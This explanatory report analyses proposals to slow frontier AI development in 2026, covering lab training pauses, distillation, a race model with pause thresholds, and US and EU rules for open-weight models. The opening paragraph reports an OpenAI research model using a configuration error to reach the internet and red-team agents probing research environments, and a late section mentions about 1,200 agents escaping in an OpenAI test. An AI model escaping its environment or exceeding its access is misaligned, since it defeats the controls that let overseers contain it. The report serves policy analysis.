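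Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again suspended training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Anthropic must have already planned the launch, but the timing shows how a rival can gain from a pause just by keeping to its schedule.

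Amodei said Anthropic moved pre-training from November to January to allow more time for safeguards, and that no safety incident, or reasonable suspicion of one, prompted the delay. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants required by law, and attributes the difference to investor pressure to keep up.

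*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pre-training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a pre-training run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Its products arrived on time, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An earlier delay may have hurt Anthropic more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

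There is no sign that investors saw Anthropic's six-week November delay as a serious loss. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) had expected a strong market reaction if a listed company did what OpenAI did in August. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved.

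A delay can also help a lab keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, head of ethics and chief futurist had all recently left. Keeping staff could be worth a good deal to a company that competes for a small number of researchers, but the value is hard to estimate.

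### How much followers depend on the leaders

If the leading closed labs all delay, how much each loses depends heavily on how much the followers learn from them. The best-documented way followers learn is distillation, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that say it harmed them. In Senate testimony in April, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, summarised reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of distillation campaigns by Chinese firms. In the most detailed report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges (Toner, 2026). All three American companies considered the campaigns a breach of contract because the firms wanted the data to train competing models.

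Accusations that Chinese labs were copying American models grew over the summer. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes to Alibaba a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. The White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data illicitly obtained from American labs, according to Chris McGuire in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports.

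Some uses of distillation are undisputed. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that Ai2 used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3 and that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it.

Distillation works because American labs now spend more than half their computing on reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the finished answers and skip most of the trial and error. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Matching a frontier model takes far more than 800,000 examples.

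According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half, or 6.5 months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, thinks that without distillation the gap could almost double from the three to six months that researchers usually estimate. Both estimates suggest that distillation roughly halves the gap, but the evidence is thin, since nobody can observe a Chinese industry that never had access to American models.

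The article in ChinaTalk instead uses the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Followers can wait for training data and practice environments to get cheaper, read about techniques that have already worked, or hire people who know them. Knowing that something is possible can also help a follower decide where to put its effort. An Epoch AI article on how labs short of computing keep up gives the example of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Blocking distillation would therefore slow followers but would not stop them from learning in these other ways.

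Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers to try to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and that it may give up about 5–7% of its revenue as a result. Based on its third-quarter revenue, that would be roughly $1 billion a quarter. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Coding is especially hard to protect because many of the model's actions run on the customer's own machine, so a customer can record them and test whether the code works.

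Some Chinese executives also want to end their dependence on American labs. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought ByteDance could keep closing the gap by copying Claude but would find it hard to pull ahead that way. Another report says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. If other labs do the same, Chinese models might trail by more at first but depend less on what American labs release.

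The usual lag figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which is little help to a lab deciding whether to wait. The lab needs to know how long the follower will take to match today's best models, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is a forecast and much less certain. A follower that relies on copying could have a short lag by the usual measure and still take a long time to reach today's best, because it would have less left to copy as it caught up.

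### The leading closed labs delay together

ChinaTalk considers what would happen if the United States limited its labs' computing or their use of AI to do research while Chinese labs carried on. The American labs would lose part of their lead, but probably not all of it. Extra computing brings diminishing returns, so a lab that gives up a large share of its computing loses less ground than one might expect. Similarly, in Gan's model, halving the share of computing that goes to research stretches an 18-month takeoff to only about 22 months, partly because the lab's total computing keeps growing.

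If the labs keep building but hold new models back from the public, ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay the same or even widen. For example, if learning from American models is worth six months to Chinese labs, and American labs hold each model for an extra six months, the models Chinese labs can learn from will be about six months older. This matches the right-hand column of the payback table. The delay postpones the closed labs' sales without giving the follower much chance to catch up, and the closed labs can use the unreleased model in their own research. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, though, such a rule wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it is barely a slowdown.

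Open-weight followers would gain less from a joint delay than its opponents usually assume. They would close some of the gap, with the amount depending on how independent they are, and their releases would stay current for longer. But customers who put off buying a better American model won't necessarily buy a Chinese one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, partly because most of them give their best models away.

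Democracies' lead over China limits how long they can jointly delay AI development. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. But Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its labs couldn't learn from American ones. The current lead would have to roughly double to allow even one extra year, which is why Amodei pairs pacing with the chip and distillation controls he had already called for.

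Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, nobody gave a clear answer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". Someone could make the same argument about a twelve-month lead.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if labs race. If a common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly, the chance falls to 6%, but the takeoff takes 69 months instead of 18. If the rule can add at most 12 months to the takeoff, the chance falls to 47%. The 75% comes from an illustrative scenario, and Gan stresses that none of these figures are estimates of real risk.

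Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. A lab racing two others needs an 8.3% reduction, because it risks losing the prize and counts only its own share of the danger. Under a common rule, the three labs would accept the same delay for a 0.25% reduction, because the rule delays them all equally and one of them still wins the prize. The comparison between the two cases is more informative than the percentages themselves.

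No such rule exists yet. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan expects it not to slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from going faster. The audits could make development safer, though.

Chip sellers lose more when the leading labs all delay than when one delays alone, because those labs place the largest orders for training. A delay of a few weeks would only postpone those orders. A long limit on computing would eliminate some of them, and other customers may not replace them quickly. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, data centres elsewhere in Asia had more capacity than they could rent out, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai reportedly had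 to push back its releases because it had fewer chips. Companies that host free models would do better, at least where those models had partly caught up with closed ones and customers had less reason to pay for a closed model.

### A race model, and a follower that stays outside it

Most arguments against a joint delay assume that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dispute this for governments. They work at institutions including KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban on superintelligence that their results favour. Their model has two states, each of which either pauses or races to build artificial superintelligence. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that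 pauses and wins has no such risk, but is less likely to beat a rival that races.

Four variables determine what each state does:

- **Capability gap**: how far the leader is ahead, which determines each side's chance of winning.
- **Winner's advantage (W)**: from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- **Cost of losing control (C)**: how bad a catastrophe would be for both sides, compared with a safe win, which has a value of 1. It can be greater than 1.
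- **Uncertainty (σ)**: how unsure the states are that superintelligence is possible and what it would take. More uncertainty makes a small lead or a burst of speed less decisive.

Let p be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15 ÷ σ be the boost a state gets from racing against a paused rival. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

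C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × p − 1

If the rival races, the state does better to pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × p − 1

If W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the two states are level (p = 0.5), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. When losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses or races depending on which it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect. Roussel and colleagues call the first case Preemption and the last Safe Harmony.

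If the leader is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning, it will pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has little chance if both pause, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers the thresholds. For example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for level states from 1.6 to about 0.8.

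In The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha argues that Amodei's first essay assumes Subversion and relies on chip controls to contain the laggard. He objects that, in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as more costly, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support his objection. In the example, a wider gap raises the level of C at which the laggard will pause from 1.6 to 3.6, but lowers the level at which the leader will pause alone from 8.9 to 1.4. Chip controls therefore make a one-sided pause easier to reach and a mutual one harder.

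Some experimental evidence supports the worry about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that a player's position in the race, its opponent's behaviour and what happened in the first round all influenced unsafe choices. These analyses were not planned in advance, and the game was short and simple compared with a real race.

A developer that stays outside the agreement and gives its models away can make a pause more attractive by reducing the winner's advantage, W, since the loser may soon be able to download something close to the winner's system. Cutting W from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for level states from 1.6 to 0.3. But this works only if the states care mainly about economic benefits. Sinha quotes Trump saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins", which amounts to setting W at its maximum, and free models for business use won't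 persuade a government that fears military defeat.

An outside follower also weakens the reason to pause. In the model, the race ends when one state succeeds, and the winner's care determines the danger. With an independent follower, two states could pause and still face the same risk a year or two later from a developer outside their agreement. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their work, and expect that adding more players would make a pause rational in fewer cases. Both effects depend on how independent the follower is. If most of its progress comes from the leaders' releases, a pause by the leaders slows it too, and racing gives it a smaller boost than the formulas assume.

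### Everyone delays, open-weight developers included

If every developer stops for six weeks, nobody's lead changes. The closed lab in the payback example earns the same money six weeks later, and in the meantime it can sell its current model without competition from a new free one. Open-weight followers keep their users and hosting income. Chip sellers lose the most, since no developer outside the agreement is left to buy chips, though orders already under contract would mostly be delayed rather than cancelled.

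A ceiling on capability has very different effects, because developers below it can keep going. A follower four months behind reaches the ceiling in about four months if it keeps up its pace, and the closed lab then has nothing better to sell than what customers can download. In the payback example, the lab's gross profit falls from $0.9 billion to $0.2 billion a month and stays there. But the lab also saves the $5 billion it would have spent on the next model. In the year after releasing its current model, it earns 4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.2 = $5.2 billion and ends with more cash than if it had kept developing new models. A real lab would save much less, because it has signed long contracts for chips and its investors have paid for growth.

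A ceiling suits open-weight developers better than a stop because it lets them catch up with companies that have far more chips, then stay level without paying for ever-larger training runs. Hosts also gain, because they can all run the best model on the market. Chip sellers lose the biggest training orders but recover some of the loss if cheaper AI brings in more users.

Agreement on any of this is still a long way off. In September Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that safety testing would have to be global to work, and so include the Chinese government, and that limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons might be possible.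 He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that this objection applies to a pause without China. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if everyone relevant joined, since Amodei's remaining objections are that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

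## Which slowdown rules can be applied to downloadable models

A government can limit the chips and training runs behind an AI model, restrict how the developer uses it for AI research, require tests before release, impose duties after release, or order a shutdown. An open-weight developer can obey any rule that applies before it publishes the weights, because it still controls every copy. After that, it can't withdraw the weights or supervise how people use them. A foreign developer may not have to obey American rules at any point, but it still needs chips, and American export law covers many of the best ones.

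### Where the proposals stand

July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement called only for help preparing for a slowdown, so it restricts nobody. September's White House accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

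Binding rules would have to come from Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, goes furthest and is the only one that deals directly with the pace of development.

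Two other bills are simpler. The AI Kill Switch Act, which House members unveiled in July, concerns shutdowns, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

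The industry has its own proposals. In September Amodei suggested three steps: outside evaluators in each lab, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with China. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Altman and Brockman's proposal relies on agreement among the labs.

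### Chips and training runs

Every developer of large models needs chips, whether it sells its models or gives them away. Congress can regulate many of the companies that sell or rent chips to Moonshot, even though it can't regulate Moonshot itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping China get advanced chips, to its trade blacklist. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of three chip bills that Amodei supports according to thezvi, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

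Chip controls slow a foreign lab's next model whether or not the lab plans to release the weights. They don't affect models already released, and distillation lets a lab that is behind get more from the chips it has. Enforcement has also been uneven. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

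A government can directly limit training within its own borders. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on training inputs. An American open-weight developer could comply as easily as a closed one, since both would train less. Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on computing power. Under his plan, regulators would block the training or deployment of models above a certain capability unless safety had improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he left the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposed no figures.

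Altman and Brockman also want limits on capability, with labs showing that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anyone with the weights can calculate perplexity, so outsiders could check an open-weight developer's compliance more easily than a closed lab's, but only after publication, when the limit could no longer keep the model out of circulation. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. This is a bigger problem for a published model, because other people can give it more reinforcement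 learning after it has passed the test.

A limit that labs agree among themselves must also comply with antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections cover it only in part. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed variations within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Meta could join such an agreement as easily as Anthropic, because members would promise to train more slowly, regardless of how they release their models. But a waiver wouldn't oblige any lab to join. Amodei's September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, called regulation of all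 American frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

The Sanders–Casar bill goes further than any of these limits. Casar says the country must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban on building such a system would apply equally to open and closed developers, and both could still release weaker models. But it is difficult to know before a training run whether the resulting model will be too powerful to control.

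Without an agreement between governments, none of these training limits binds a foreign lab, and such an agreement would be hard to verify. Amodei bases his idea of a speed limit on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Free release gives outsiders some evidence, since they can test a published model and see that its developer has passed a limit. But that evidence comes only after release, and a lab may keep its best model private, as Meta does with Muse Wonder.

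### Using a new model to build the next one

Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is used to help build the next one. The wait would not apply to safety work, and the regulator could extend it. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit self-improvement.

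An open-weight developer could follow a rule that bars its own researchers from using a model for 90 days. But if Meta published the weights on the first day, Moonshot could use the model for research immediately while Meta waited, which would give Meta a reason to publish later or not at all. A closed lab can sell access to its model during the wait and try to detect customers who use it to build competing models. For an open-weight developer, the rule would work only if it also delayed publication.

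Foreign open-weight labs would not have to wait, and they aren't far behind. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the launch of a closed model that was equally capable by Raschka's measure. If a 90-day wait started at launch, the closed lab would begin using its model for research 26 days after anyone could download an equally capable one. With a 60-day wait, it would begin four days before. The 64-day lag is unusually short, and a lab could serve some or all of the wait before launch if the period started when it finished the model. But a wait much longer than 90 days would give followers an advantage unless governments restricted them too.

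Evaluators inside a lab can check whether it is observing the wait. Amodei wants a team from an organisation such as METR to have employee-like access, to examine how a lab trains its models and report incidents. An open-weight developer also has good reason to let evaluators in, because the weights alone don't show how the lab made or used the model. Chinese labs would probably accept American evaluators only as part of a wider agreement between the two governments.

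### Tests before release

MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent organisations to verify that models are safe, while SAFE would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal or external use. According to King & Spalding, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require frontier providers to give the National Security Agency access to their models. A domestic open-weight developer can comply with all of these bills, but must do so before it publishes a model because it can't correct a mistake later.

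A framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would let an agency act if a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed lab's safeguards include software that monitors requests and refuses dangerous ones, but someone who downloads a model can switch off that software and train away the model's own refusals. Testers would therefore have to assess an open-weight model without these safeguards, so a model that passes as a paid service could fail as a download.

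The original July text of Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) reflected this difference by listing the release of a model's weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could sell access to a model first and have it assessed again before publishing the weights. Moonshot already leaves time between the two steps, having launched K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. It also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. That safeguard remains in the downloaded model, though someone with enough data and chips could train the ability back in.

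A testing rule has no force if no result can stop a release. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, argues that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets people put any model they like on Hugging Face regardless of what the government decides. Advocates of open models can reasonably ask for a high threshold and fair tests, but a complete exemption would leave even the most capable open model untested.

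An American testing rule can't stop Moonshot from publishing in Beijing. It could stop American companies from hosting an untested model, which would matter commercially because few customers can run K3 themselves. It would do less to stop a well-funded attacker who has downloaded the model. Only the Chinese government could impose tests on Moonshot, which is why Amodei says testing has to be global.

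### Thresholds that a free model can fall below

Most proposals exempt small developers, and how they define "small" matters a great deal for free models. Anthropic's June framework applies to a developer that meets two conditions:

- **Computing**: it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- **Money**: it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

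Revenue is a reasonable guide to how widely a paid model is used, but a poor one for a free model. Suppose two labs each train an equally capable model with 3 × 10^25 operations and spend $600 million a year on research and development. One sells access and earns $700 million a year, so the framework applies to it. The other publishes the weights and earns $50 million a year from hosting, so it doesn't have to test its model, publish a risk report or let an outside evaluator in. The exempt lab's model may have more users, and nobody can withdraw it.

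The spending test covers the richest sponsors of free models, such as Nvidia and Meta. It misses sponsors who spend less, and this gap will grow as the cost of matching last year's best model falls.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have left a larger gap. It required "large" developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A company counted as large if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, over the previous three years, had taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Anthropic's framework requires high revenue or high spending, but the bill required both. A lab with rich donors could spend $4.5 billion over three years, earn $40 million and not have to publish or follow a safety framework under the bill, though Anthropic's framework would apply to it. The bill required assessments by independent verifiers only for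 companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Meta would meet the revenue tests through advertising, because the bill counted all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI.

The computing threshold can also miss free models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for every token of text. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so each token would take about 250 billion operations, and 10^25 operations would be enough for about 40 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and the July bill counted it, but a capable model built this way could stay well below 10^26 operations.

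Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could only raise the thresholds, so it could not later lower them to cover open models, which is what critics worry about. thezvi reports that the first analysis of the bill he saw made this complaint, while conceding that the bill didn't kill open source. The restriction protects small developers, but it also means that the regulator couldn't lower the thresholds if dangerous models became cheap to train.

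The exemptions are deliberate. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Critics who say such rules protect established firms don't accept this. Anthropic also acknowledges in its framework that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense. Such a threshold would apply equally to free and paid models. But someone would have to test models from developers too small to be regulated, perhaps with a short screening test run by a regulator or a site like Hugging Face.

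### Europe's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from certain requirements based on their licence, not the developer's size. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer that qualifies doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers of general-purpose models must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of its training data.

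The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. Developers of these models have to evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model, whatever the licence. IEEE Spectrum also lists notifying the authorities of test results and keeping exhaustive research records among the duties. American bills often use a higher computing threshold and add a test of cost or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The lab in the earlier example, with 3 × 10^25 operations and $50 million in revenue, would therefore have full duties in Europe but none under Anthropic's framework or the July FRONTIER text.

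Licences that are open only to some users don't qualify either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if it requires separate commercial agreements for particular uses. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require large hosting businesses to make such an agreement, so neither would qualify, however much computing power its training used. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does qualify.

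The Act also covers foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and the Commission can fine them or ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot would have to comply to do business in Europe, but if it left that market, Europeans could still download the model elsewhere.

### Duties and shutdown orders after release

Several proposals assume that a developer can change or withdraw a model after release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to aircraft and wanted regulators to be able to have an unsafe model's release "blocked or reversed". Anthropic's framework includes fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects its violations and, in extreme cases, an order to restrict access to models already in use. Fines and release bans work against any domestic developer, but an order to restrict access works only while customers use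 the model through its developer or another host that the agency can give orders to.

The AI Kill Switch Act depends most on this assumption. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), it would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. It would also require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down the systems it covers (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Its effect on open models depends on how those systems are defined. If they include every running copy of a model, a covered developer can't comply after publishing the weights, so the duty amounts to a ban on open release. If they include only systems that the developer runs, Meta could comply by being able to switch off its own servers, but the duty would not affect other copies.

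Tech Policy Press notes that Hugging Face hosts two million open models, many of which can run on a laptop, so no single action could shut them all down. Regulating hosts is more practical. A government could cut off most ordinary customers by ordering American cloud companies to stop serving a model and Hugging Face to remove it. But CSIS points out that two existing state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties only on developers. California's defunct SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

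Incident reporting and liability are milder ways to influence developers after release. An open-weight developer can report what it learns, but it doesn't see what most users do. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a customer downloads a model, retrains it and gives it access to a company's email, courts would have to decide how much of the damage was the original developer's fault. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) includes the question of who is responsible for AI's failures in the debate over openness. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, thinks courts should apportion responsibility by fault, which would let them divide it between the developer and the person who modified the model. Suing a Chinese developer in an American court would often be pointless, so injured people would probably sue the customer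 or the host instead.

### Chinese models and the law on banning a file

After Kimi K3 appeared, Trump administration officials considered stronger action, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed another reported option, a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. His reasons were that people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that his main worry is a powerful model that the Chinese military might use in secret.

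Amodei also said the administration's approach, as reported in July, was to test frontier models before deployment and open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That gives Washington a say over what American frontier labs release, but not over what Moonshot publishes. The administration's November measures against Chinese AI applied to chips.

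A ban on publishing or downloading a model would also face legal obstacles. American export rules generally exempt software that its owner has published. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but left published weights exempt. The Trump administration dropped those controls that May. Sanctions law also has an exemption, which prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to block the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop Trump's first attempt to ban downloads of the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials. Congress could remove either exemption.

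Congress can't override the First Amendment, however, and courts have sometimes protected computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician challenged a rule requiring a government licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less well to models, because people can't read ideas in a trillion weights as they can in source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for copying DVDs. It did so because the order was aimed at what the program did, but copies remained easy to find after the ruling.

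A government would have a better chance of restricting business use than publication. It could forbid federal agencies and their contractors to use Chinese models, or forbid companies to pay Moonshot for a hosting licence. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and a downloaded model running on an American server need not send data to China. A ban on such models would need some other justification, such as hidden flaws or dangerous abilities, supported by evidence.

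### Stopping frontier training while leaving current open models alone

People who want to slow the frontier can avoid most of these legal problems by leaving existing open models alone. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic would implement the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by slowing the best models without constraining those catching up, and that this would help challengers, including open-weight ones. The main dangers he described in September were labs using AI to build more capable AI and agents escaping control inside those labs. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped during OpenAI's July test ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on a closed one. A restriction on downloadable models would therefore not have prevented the incident. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and regulators can find them. Restricting files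 that people have already copied would be costly and achieve little.

This argument holds for current models but gets weaker as a slowdown continues. If the best closed models stop improving, followers reach their level within months. Unless regulators extend the limit to these followers, an open-weight lab can then overtake the companies that stopped. A limit based on capability would cover every domestic lab that reached the threshold, whatever its revenue or licence, and chip controls would be the main way to slow foreign labs.

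Developers can use existing open models to get around a limit on training. If the limit is 10^26 operations and a published model took 9 × 10^25 to train, a lab could download it and train it with another 2 × 10^25. Each run would be below the limit, but the resulting model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 in total. Regulators could prevent this by counting the computation used to train the downloaded model, although they would have to know how much its developer used. This rule would restrict further training of open models, but not running them.

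Hashim and colleagues note that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the stronger bills, would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Open models are two to six months behind closed ones on general measures of capability, so people will probably be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones before the delayed rules begin.

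The table assumes American rules, with every developer large enough to fall under them.

| Type of rule | Closed American developer | American open-weight developer | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Don't restrict its training at home | Don't restrict its training at home | Slow it through the companies that sell or rent it chips; distillation and smuggling weaken the effect |
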